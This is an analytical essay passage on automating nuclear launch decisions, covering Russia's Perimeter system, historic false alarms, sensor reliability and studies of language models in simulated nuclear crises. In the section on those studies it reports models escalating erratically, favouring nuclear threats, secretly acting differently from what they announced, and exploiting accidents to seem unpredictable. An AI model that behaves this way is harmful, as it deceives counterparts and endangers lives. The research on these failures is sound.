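Suppose the leadership has activated the system during a crisis, and a single missile, launched by mistake, destroys the General Staff's headquarters. Under the system's rule, the nuclear explosion and the loss of contact would trigger full retaliation. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might not have retaliated after a single explosion, presumably because they would have thought it was an accident. Officers in a bunker could at least wait to see whether a second explosion followed, but a fully automatic system would wait only if its designers had anticipated this situation.

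Soviet designers were aware of the danger and wanted the wider command system to make an unauthorised launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. They would have struggled to show that an automatic trigger met that standard, because nobody could test it in a real nuclear war.

RAND treats a false signal from Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war. It describes the system as automated and able to allow a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. That description would fit with or without officers in the bunker, so it doesn't show whether Perimeter was fully automatic.

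### Perimeter today

Perimeter remained in place after the Soviet Union collapsed. The 2001 chapter reports that modified versions of the newer SS-25 had replaced the converted SS-17 and SS-20 missiles that Perimeter once used as command rockets. Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that the system was still in place but on lower alert. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that it existed and was on combat duty.

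The most specific later claim comes from General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces. A Russian news agency reported his 2018 interview under a headline claiming that Russia had modernised Perimeter; Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates the report. In November 2020 President Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems, according to The Moscow Times (2020), but those systems include far more than Perimeter. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in July 2025 during an online quarrel with President Trump, but his remark is better evidence of the system's value as a threat than of its condition.

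Perimeter is therefore probably still in service, but there is no public evidence that Russia has added an automatic trigger. "Modernised" could mean a new radio, a new rocket or new software.

### American answers to the same fear

The United States dealt with the danger of decapitation partly through pre-delegation. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorized some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach the president. Blair writes that such arrangements lasted until at least the mid-1980s, and that the usual conditions were a loss of contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter checked for nearly the same conditions. In 1993, Blair presumed that the arrangements were still in effect, but their present status is secret.

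Orders written for people can be as crude as rules built into a machine. Declassified notes of an October 1968 White House meeting describe orders for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing during an attack, even if the attack was small, accidental or non-nuclear. President Johnson approved changes that allowed a limited response. Under the earlier orders, an officer might have noticed that a full strike made no sense in the circumstances, whereas a machine following the same rule would have launched it.

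Britain's "letters of last resort" are another solution that relies on people. Each prime minister writes sealed instructions telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

The United States also built command rockets. The Emergency Rocket Communications System entered service in 1963 and, from 1967 to 1991, used Minuteman missiles with radio transmitters instead of warheads. Staff would record a coded voice message, and the rocket would broadcast it from high altitude to bomber and missile crews. The crews had to authenticate the message and carry it out themselves, whereas Perimeter's signal could directly launch missiles from their silos.

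Korobushin told Hines that American airborne command posts used a recording of the president's voice to activate launches, and that the Soviets developed "a similar but better system" in 1977. He was probably confusing the aircraft with the rockets that carried recorded messages. If other Soviet officers shared this belief, they may have thought they were copying an American system that was more automatic than the real one.

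The American rockets were a means of communication, and pre-delegation leaves the decision to an officer, so neither fits any of the three meanings of an autonomous nuclear system. The United States also had sensors that could detect nuclear explosions around the world, so it had the main parts of an automatic system. It never connected them into one because it feared accidents, according to the part of Thompson's article reposted by Xeno (2009). A few American analysts have since proposed an equivalent of Perimeter.

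### Poseidon

Poseidon is an autonomous delivery vehicle, if it works as Russia describes. It is a nuclear-powered torpedo about 20 metres long, and Russia has built a submarine, the Belgorod, to carry it. In 2015 Russian television showed, apparently by accident, a drawing of the weapon that gave a range of 10,000 km and a depth of about 1,000 metres. Putin announced the weapon in March 2018.

On 29 October 2025 Putin said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon torpedo the day before and that its reactor had run for some time. He did not say how far it travelled. The test may have shown that the launch and the reactor work, but there is no public evidence that a Poseidon has crossed an ocean or found a target at the other end.

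Russia has published almost nothing about the torpedo's guidance. Satellite signals don't penetrate deep water, so it presumably uses inertial navigation, which calculates position from the vehicle's own movements and accumulates errors over time. A drift of one kilometre an hour would put it 168 km off course after a week, so it would need either much better instruments or a way to correct its position, such as comparing the seabed with a stored map. It might also use sonar to avoid obstacles. But it would not have to choose a target, because a harbour stays in one place.

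Putin's 2018 speech also listed aircraft carrier groups among the possible targets, and attacking them would require much more autonomy. A carrier moving at 50 km/h can travel 8,400 km in a week. Planners could not give the torpedo a fixed destination, so unless it received updates it would have to search for the ships and recognise them. If its orders were to attack any carrier it found in an area, it would be an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, although people would still have made the decision to use a nuclear weapon.

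### Burevestnik

Burevestnik is an autonomous delivery vehicle, a nuclear-armed cruise missile that a small reactor is meant to keep in the air for many hours so that it can fly around radars and missile defences. American intelligence reportedly counted four early tests between November 2017 and February 2018, all of which ended in crashes, with the longest flight lasting about two minutes. In August 2019 an explosion on the White Sea coast killed five specialists from Russia's nuclear agency. American officials linked it to an attempt to recover a crashed Burevestnik from the sea.

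Russia later claimed much better results. General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, told Putin on 26 October 2025 that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours on 21 October, which would be an average of roughly 930 km/h, about as fast as an airliner. Norwegian intelligence confirmed a launch from the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, but the distance and duration are Gerasimov's figures. By the end of 2025, Russia had not announced a more ambitious test of either weapon.

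Burevestnik's self-guidance is probably its least novel feature. In the 1980s, American Tomahawk cruise missiles steered themselves by comparing the height of the ground below with stored maps. That method doesn't work over open sea, so Burevestnik would need satellite navigation or very accurate inertial instruments for a long ocean crossing. Nobody outside Russia has published reliable information on which it uses.

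Better navigation would not bring either weapon closer to deciding whether to launch, because a program can guide a weapon precisely to its coordinates without any information about whether a war has begun. A navigation fault could destroy the wrong city, but only after someone had launched an armed weapon.

Russia has not disclosed whether it can recall either weapon after launch. Radio could reach a missile in flight, and extremely low-frequency signals, which carry very little information, can reach a deep submarine. But a recall link would give an enemy a signal to jam or imitate, so the designers have a military reason to leave it out.

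## Whether a machine could judge a nuclear crisis correctly

A machine authorised to launch would have to recognise false alarms and judge whether an enemy's preparations were a bluff. American and Soviet warning computers have reported attacks that were not happening, and each time people caught the mistake. Better software might have prevented several of those errors, but nobody can show that it would judge a new crisis correctly. In tests that put language models in charge of imaginary countries, the models were often inconsistent and sometimes quick to threaten nuclear war.

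### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack on the United States. So did screens at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. NORAD officers checked directly with the radar stations and satellites, found that no sensor had detected a launch, and decided within about six minutes that there was no attack. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning computer.

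On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, and soon many more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. But the number of missiles kept changing without any pattern, different command posts saw different numbers, and the sensors had detected nothing. The fault returned three days later. Engineers traced it to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's data to the other command posts. This equipment constantly tested the link by sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The failing chip turned some zeros into twos.

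Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the American failures, counted 147 occasions in the 18 months to June 1980 when officers had to evaluate signals that might have been an attack, or about one every four days. Very few went as far as the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980.

The best-known Soviet case came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the satellite warning system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Relations were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flare of rocket engines.

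Petrov later told David Hoffman that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had faults, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Still, he said years afterwards that he had thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation whatever he told them, so popular accounts that credit him alone with preventing a war probably overstate his role.

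The American officers found the mistakes by comparing the alarm with a source that the fault had not affected. A simple program could make that comparison. Petrov relied on his idea of how a war would begin, which is harder to put into software. His idea could also have been wrong, because a strike meant to kill the Soviet leadership might have started with only a few missiles.

### How likely is an alarm to be real?

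Attacks are so rare that even a good sensor produces mostly false alarms. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, makes it possible to work out how many. If A is an attack and S is an alarm, then:

P(A given S) = P(S given A) × P(A) ÷ [P(S given A) × P(A) + P(S given no A) × P(no A)]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and that a sensor always detects a real attack but also raises a false alarm one day in a thousand. Over a million days it would report about one real attack and 1,000 false ones, so about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

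A second sensor that is equally good and completely independent would give a false alarm on only one of the 1,000 days when the first did. Over a million days, both would report an attack on the same day about twice, once correctly and once by mistake, so a double alarm has about a one in two chance of being real.

The result in this example depends mostly on the sensors' errors being independent. Suppose that a single fault, such as the error in data-combining software described earlier, triggers both sensors on one day in 10,000. Over a million days that fault would produce 100 false double alarms, and the chance that a given double alarm was real would fall from one in two to about one in a hundred. A third sensor would hardly help if the same fault triggered it too.

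| Assumed chance of an attack that day | One sensor | Two independent sensors | Two sensors with a shared fault one day in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% | 50% | 1% |
| One in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 9% |
| One in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 91% |

The 1979 alarm was an extreme case of a shared fault. The test data entered the system after it had combined the sensors' reports, so adding satellites would not have prevented the alarm.

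The table also shows how much the result depends on the assumed chance of an attack. A double alarm that is probably false on a quiet day is probably true at the height of a crisis. No sensor measures that chance, and it can't be calculated from past nuclear missile attacks because there haven't been any. Someone would have to set the number or have the machine infer it from intelligence reports. If the number were too high, the machine would classify a false alarm from a single faulty sensor as an attack.

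If there is a 91 percent chance that an attack is real, launching in response carries a 9 percent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what a government would lose by waiting. A country with submarines safely at sea would lose much less than one whose whole arsenal could be destroyed on the ground.

### There is almost nothing to train it on

Machine-learning programs learn from examples. Warning software has plenty of examples of rocket launches, because countries regularly test missiles and put satellites into orbit.

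No one has ever attacked with nuclear missiles, so there are no real examples from which a program could learn to recognize such an attack. Developers can simulate one, but then the program learns their assumptions about how an enemy would attack. If they assume that a war would start with hundreds of missiles, the program will tend to treat a warning of five as a false alarm, as Petrov did, and an enemy who knew that could launch only five.

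Crises are even harder for a machine to learn to judge because there have been few of them and people disagree about how to label them. In November 1983, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared that it was cover for a real attack. A developer using it as a training example would have to label it "nearly a war" or "routine exercise" without an agreed answer to check against.

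The same shortage makes testing close to impossible. By the same arithmetic as for conventional weapons, testers would need about three million days (more than 8,000 years) without a mistake to show that a system would wrongly order a launch on fewer than one day in a million. They could run simulated days much faster, but simulations would leave out the faults that nobody thought to include. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. He considers exercises and wargames essential but not sufficient.

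### An enemy can choose the errors

The Bayes example covers only false alarms that happen by chance, but an enemy who understood the system could also cause them deliberately or hide a real attack.

Since 2013, computer scientists have known that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture. Fooling an infrared satellite this way would be harder than altering a digital photo, because the attacker doesn't control what the sensor receives. But an attacker could point a laser at the satellite, launch decoy rockets, or break into the network and insert false data, much as the test data entered NORAD's computer by accident in 1979.

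A third country or a terrorist group that wanted two nuclear rivals to fight might make one of them believe that it was under attack. A country planning a real first strike might also set off one false alarm after another until its rival stopped believing them.

Deception also makes extra sensors less useful, because an enemy could plan to fool a satellite and a radar at the same time. The formula then lacks a stable rate of false alarms, since the rate depends on the enemy's intentions and abilities.

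Leaders mislead each other in less technical ways too. A government may send its submarines to sea and move its mobile missiles out of their garages because it wants to look determined or because it is about to attack. People often misread such moves, and a program trained on past crises would have learned only from cases in which nobody went on to attack with nuclear weapons.

### Would a person catch the machine's mistakes?

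The usual safeguard is to have an officer check the machine's output, but automation bias makes that check weaker than it looks. In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events it didn't report. They also followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be completely reliable, contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

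Having time to check a warning could greatly reduce how often officers accept a false one. Suppose, for illustration, that a program wrongly reports an attack one day in 10,000. If officers check the original sensor data and reject 99 of every 100 false reports, they will accept one about once in a million days. If they are short of time and accept half of them, they will accept one about once in 20,000 days, or 50 times as often.

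Making the program more reliable does not entirely solve the problem. Petrov had good reason to doubt a new system with known faults. An officer whose system had made no mistakes for 20 years would have less reason to doubt it and no practice at rejecting its reports. Training can make this worse if it teaches people to trust the software, as it did with the Patriot crews in 2003.

Regular drills with planted errors might help. Officers could also assess the raw data themselves before they see the program's conclusion. That would preserve some independence but use up time that AI is supposed to save.

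### People make mistakes too

Supporters of automation can fairly reply that without it, a frightened and tired person makes the judgment. Human error played a part in several of the false alarms. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had given advance notice of the launch, but it had not reached the radar crews. A program that compared each detection with a list of announced launches would probably have identified the rocket within seconds.

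Software could also have helped in the other cases. An ordinary error-checking code, which needs no AI, would have exposed the corrupted messages of June 1980. The positions of the sun and the satellite are predictable, so a program could have warned Petrov that reflections were likely that night. Machine learning might be good at recognising unusual reflections that nobody had described in advance.

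The human record is also less reassuring than it seems. No country has launched a nuclear weapon by mistake in the 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949, but that record is statistically compatible with a risk of mistaken launch as high as 4 percent a year. The absence of mistaken launches may be due to good judgment or to luck.

These arguments are strongest for a program that can challenge an alarm but not confirm one. Suppose that, in the single-sensor example, such a program rejected 90 percent of false alarms and 1 percent of real ones. The share of remaining alarms that were real would rise from one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. About 99 in 100 would still be false, far too many to justify launching automatically.

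### Early tests of language models

Warning software is built for narrow questions about sensor data, but a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can recommend what to do from a written description of a whole crisis. Researchers have therefore begun to test these models in the role of a national leader or adviser.

In one of the first studies, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions. In each simulation, copies of a single model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, with actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points (a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack) and scored how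 far the countries escalated.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study in which most of the models escalated suddenly and in no reliable pattern. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The models are now obsolete, so the study matters mainly because later studies built on it.

Other researchers have found that small changes to a test can change its result. Jensen and colleagues report that Shrivastava and colleagues got different decisions when they reworded a crisis prompt or ran it again. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. In a US–China wargame without nuclear options, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts and were affected by changes to the scenario.

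### What the "95 percent" counts

In February 2026 many newspapers reported that AI models had chosen nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated wars. The figure comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, totalling 329 turns, against one another and against copies of themselves. Two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, faced each other in seven scenarios.

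On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Payne gave each option a score from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

He uses "95 percent" for two separate results. The first is the share of games in which both sides went at least as far as nuclear signalling, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The second is the share with tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets in the area of fighting. There were 21 games, so each figure must mean 20 of them. The one game without tactical use was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

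Sources disagree about what the 95 percent figure measures. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to signalling, but Payne's quotation further down the article refers to tactical nuclear use. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes the figure as the share of games in which at least one side signalled, but in Payne's paper that happened in every game. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75 percent for tactical use, which is close to the average of the models' individual rates of 86 percent for Claude, 79 percent for Gemini and 64 percent for GPT-5.2.

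The figure for tactical use may also be slightly too high. Payne counts any move that scores 450 or more, but the moves at 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities, not attacks. He mentions three occasions when a model threatened a strategic strike when the crisis had not crossed the nuclear threshold. Even if those were three different games in which nobody later used a nuclear weapon, the total would still be 17 of 21, or 81 percent.

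All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It occurred three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that gave every nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that these accidents could only make a move more aggressive. Real accidents can also make a move less aggressive, such as when an order to attack fails to arrive.

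### How the game's rules affected the result

Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that made the more aggressive move gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggressiveness, and a lead of five points won outright. The models never chose any of the eight concessions, but this is less alarming than it looks because a concession would usually have lost them territory. They did choose to return all forces to their starting positions 45 times.

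Results vary between simulations. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes AI-simulated crises in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Under Payne's rules, by contrast, every game had a winner.

Payne's most striking result is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, its highest move was typically to send tactical nuclear weapons forward, with a median score of 175, compared with 900 in deadline games. Against other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of eight with deadlines. If its six wins had fallen at random among those 12 games, all six would have been in deadline games only about 3 percent of the time. That is suggestive for so few games, but Payne looked at many patterns, and some would have stood out by chance.

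But Payne built deadlines into particular scenarios, and their descriptions were also more frightening. One included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations". In another, defeat would mean the regime's destruction, and the description added that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. He also did not rerun the same situations in different words, so it's unclear how much of the aggression came from the phrasing.

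The models' predictions of each other's moves are more relevant to whether a machine could judge a crisis. Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.2 and 51 percent for Gemini. The test is easy at the lower end of the scale because all 11 conventional options score between 3 and 100, so a prediction of 50 counts as accurate whichever of them the opponent picks.

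Some of the models' worst errors came when the stakes were highest. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was almost four points ahead and wrote that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities instead and won. Gemini made a similar mistake in another game, after noting that GPT-5.2's earlier bluffs might be hiding preparations for a real strike.

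The models also didn't handle accidents in a way that would calm a crisis. Only the side that made an accidental move knew it was an accident, and it could have told its opponent. But in their written reasoning, some models treated the accident as a chance to look unpredictable. A human leader might do that too, and Payne's study can't settle whether people would have behaved better. The Substack article *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* points out that no humans played the same scenarios, whereas Lamparth and colleagues used 214 experts.

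### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, ran a much larger test in 2026 that addressed some of these problems. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and added or removed certain sentences to produce 9,514 prompts. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models and collected about 380,000 responses.

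The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. In the escalation scenarios, each had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers shuffled the options every time so that a preference for a certain position, such as the first, would not distort the results.

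Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of responses. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of responses, and Claude never chose it.

That differs so much from 95 percent partly because the two studies count different things. Payne's figure covers any use by either side at any point in a game, and his games lasted about 16 turns on average. If two players each had a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on every turn, at least one of them would use one in about 48 percent of 16-turn games. Payne's rules and scenarios probably account for much of the rest of the gap.

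The benchmark's more serious finding is that the models were inconsistent. When given the same escalation prompt five times, with only the order of the options changed, they gave the same answer every time for just 43 percent of prompts. For 24 percent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42 percent.

However, consistency doesn't guarantee caution. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also chose nuclear use more often than any other model.

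The models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, in otherwise identical situations. This difference could be a bias picked up in training or a reasonable reflection of how different countries plan to use their weapons, and the study's design can't distinguish between the two.

Wording mattered less than Payne's results might suggest. Adding one sentence about a threat to the state's survival and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response increased the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. The researchers did not test deadlines in a continuing game, where a model's input can show that the model is about to lose.

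The benchmark is limited by its multiple-choice format, which doesn't let models ask for more information, consult allies or attach conditions, as real advisers can. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 responses. The benchmark also had no correct answers to compare with and no human participants, so it can show that a model's answers contradict each other, but not that a person would have advised better.

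### From a simulated launch to a real one

These studies show that some language models readily recommend nuclear threats and give unstable advice in some artificial situations. Newer models may behave differently. But a model launches weapons in Payne's game because the rules put it in charge, so the results don't show whether a government would put one in charge. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. That choice belongs to political leaders, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that they will keep it.

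If anything, a government that took the results seriously would have another reason to refuse to put a model in command. A model that gives erratic advice would be even worse as a commander, and every later version would need testing again.

The results are more relevant to decision support. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. For example, a staff officer might ask a model for five possible responses to a crisis and receive two that involve nuclear threats, when another run might have produced none. A president shown this short list would have no way of knowing that it depended partly on chance. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people who receive such advice, so their results can't show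 how often an officer would notice and reject a bad recommendation.

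## Why a state might automate a launch, and why it might refuse

Governments could have automated nuclear retaliation decades ago, but even the Soviet Perimeter system probably left the last decision to officers. A government might automate that decision too if it fears that an attack will kill its leaders first, that it will have no time to decide, that it is about to lose a conventional war, or that its officers will disobey. It may also want to make a threat that an enemy can't dismiss. But most of these problems have other remedies, so automation would probably make sense only for a state with several of these motives at once and few alternatives.

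### What each motive takes for granted

A state that fears decapitation has a reason to automate only if an enemy could kill everyone with launch authority before they used it, and if enough weapons would survive to make retaliation worthwhile. Even then, the government could authorise surviving officers to launch, as Eisenhower did, or put sealed orders on submarines, as British prime ministers do. Automation is better than these options only if the government can't reach its officers or doesn't trust them.

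In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, formerly the State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, says Perimeter exists because Russian leaders did not trust their people to use nuclear weapons. He says an American president can expect trained crews to obey, so automating the American chain of command would add a lot of risk for little benefit.

His explanation fits one part of Perimeter well, because the command rockets could launch missiles from their silos without the crews. It fits the bunker less well, because leaders who distrusted all their officers would hardly have left the final choice to a few of them. Perhaps they thought a handful of officers would be easier to vet than hundreds of missile crews. Full automation would still require trust, because the leaders would depend on the engineers who wrote and maintained the software.

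Shortage of time matters mainly to a government without submarines or other forces that would survive an attack.

A newer motive is the fear of conventional defeat. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI may speed up conventional war so much that governments fear a sudden collapse and automate early to protect themselves from decapitation. A state that was already losing might also turn to nuclear threats to stop the fighting. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

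Suppose a small nuclear power loses half its air force and most of its radars in a week. Its leaders expect the next strikes to hit the capital, so they switch on an automatic launch system and announce it, which might make the enemy hesitate. But if the system treats silence from the capital as a sign of nuclear attack, it is most likely to be wrong during a war like this, when conventional strikes are already cutting cables and destroying radio masts.

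### The proposal for an American dead hand

The best-known argument for automation comes from the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They start from what they call attack-time compression. Missiles had already cut the warning of a Soviet attack from hours in the 1950s, when the threat came from bombers, to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin fear that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles will shorten it again, perhaps so much that an attack could disable American NC3 before the president can respond. They quote a RAND engineer who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch.

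They consider three ways out that don't require automation:

- The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It would have to accept many deaths in the first strike and rework a modernisation plan that was due to cost $494 billion over ten years.
- It could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to strike, a policy they call "antithetical to American values".
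- It could place fast weapons near its rivals so that both sides felt equally exposed and agreed to arms control. That would fail if one nuclear power, such as China, refused to take part.

Their fourth option is an NC3 system that uses AI. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks, and the system would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces. They acknowledge that it would go well beyond Perimeter, since it would assess the incoming threat itself. But they also say that AI's failures are numerous, and that a program can master the board game Go by playing it over and over, which is impossible with nuclear war. Whichever option the country chooses, they write, their main concern is that there is less and less time to decide.

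Two weeks later, *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin answered that kind of reading five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (War on the Rocks), rejecting general AI and describing the system in more detail.

After an election, the new president would review attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster than today's system and show the president the option closest to what they had chosen earlier. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons, match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the chosen response. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary. Several algorithms of different designs would perform each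 task, and a person would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

The plan has the president choose responses in peacetime, which has merit even without an automatic mode because it would at least make a president think about them. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president would otherwise face the decision for the first time in a real attack.

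Automatic mode would be a form of conditional automatic retaliation, but with a more dangerous trigger than Perimeter's. Perimeter required actual nuclear explosions, whereas the American system would launch on warning, so a false alarm alone could start a war. Lowther and McGiffin say the design avoids giving AI the authority to decide, because the president has already chosen the responses. But in automatic mode, software would still judge whether an attack was under way.

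Requiring several algorithms to agree would catch some errors in the algorithms, but not bad data that reached all of them, as in the false alarm of 1979. Having a person settle disagreements would use up the minutes the system is supposed to save.

### What the critics answered

In *Whither Skynet?*, a reply to the original article, O'Brien (2019) argues that the new Russian weapons change little. Long-range glide vehicles are slower than ordinary missiles, and a Poseidon torpedo can't reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. He takes cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast more seriously, but says Washington has been exposed to them for decades.

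The six-minute figure supports him, because a missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers only about 550 km in that time. Submarines near the coast could already strike quickly during the Cold War, and American planners responded by dispersing leaders and command posts.

O'Brien sees a role for AI in analyzing intelligence. In 1962, American analysts had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. They did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis, and he thinks software could have done so almost at once. But he wants people to keep the launch decision because a launch system, unlike a program playing Go, could not rely on its data. He expects an enemy to feed false data to American sensors before a war and destroy many of them once it began.

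He also lists cheaper precautions, including mobile command posts, letters of last resort for submarines, and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft. These would help someone with authority survive long enough to order retaliation, though they would not save missile silos.

Lowther and McGiffin object to relying on a second strike mainly because many Americans would die first. But many would also die under their plan if an enemy attacked anyway, since launching American missiles doesn't stop the ones already in flight. The dead hand saves lives only if it deters the attack, and a submarine force that an enemy can't find also deters attacks.

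The argument therefore depends heavily on whether submarines stay hidden. McGuire is "profoundly worried" that AI will help rivals detect submarines' faint traces in sensor data, and he would not bet on the submarines' safety over the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official who took part in the same conversation, doesn't think the oceans are close to becoming transparent. If McGuire is right, the United States would have a much stronger reason to worry about launching in time, but it would also have other ways to respond, such as mobile missiles or better protection for its submarines.

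### Threats that are hard to take back

The motives discussed so far are defensive, but automation might also help a state get its way by making its nuclear threats more believable. If both sides can retaliate, carrying out a nuclear threat would be close to suicide, so the threatened country has good reason to think it's a bluff.

The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can prevent a crash. Schelling also imagined a "little black box" that would launch weapons by itself. According to War on the Rocks, the reasoning is that the "more automatic it is, the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions".

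Suppose one country threatens a nuclear strike unless another stays out of a border war. If the second country backs down, it loses 1 unit. If it defies the threat and the strike comes, it loses 20. If it believes the probability of a strike is *p*, its expected loss from defiance is 20 × *p*. That is more than 1 when *p* is above 5 percent, so it should back down in that case.

If the target thinks there is a 3 percent chance that a human leader would carry out the threat, it should defy him. If he hands the decision to a machine and the target's estimate rises to 8 percent, the target should back down, even though it still thinks a strike is very unlikely.

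The risk of accidents undermines this, because backing down no longer guarantees safety if the machine might fire anyway. The target should then back down only if defying the threat would make a strike more than five percentage points more likely than complying would.

| Who controls the launch | Chance of a strike after defiance | Chance after backing down | Risk that backing down removes | Better choice for the target |
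|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader | 3% | 0% | 3 points | Defy |
| A machine that never misfires | 8% | 0% | 8 points | Back down |
| A machine that sometimes misfires | 8% | 1% | 7 points | Back down |
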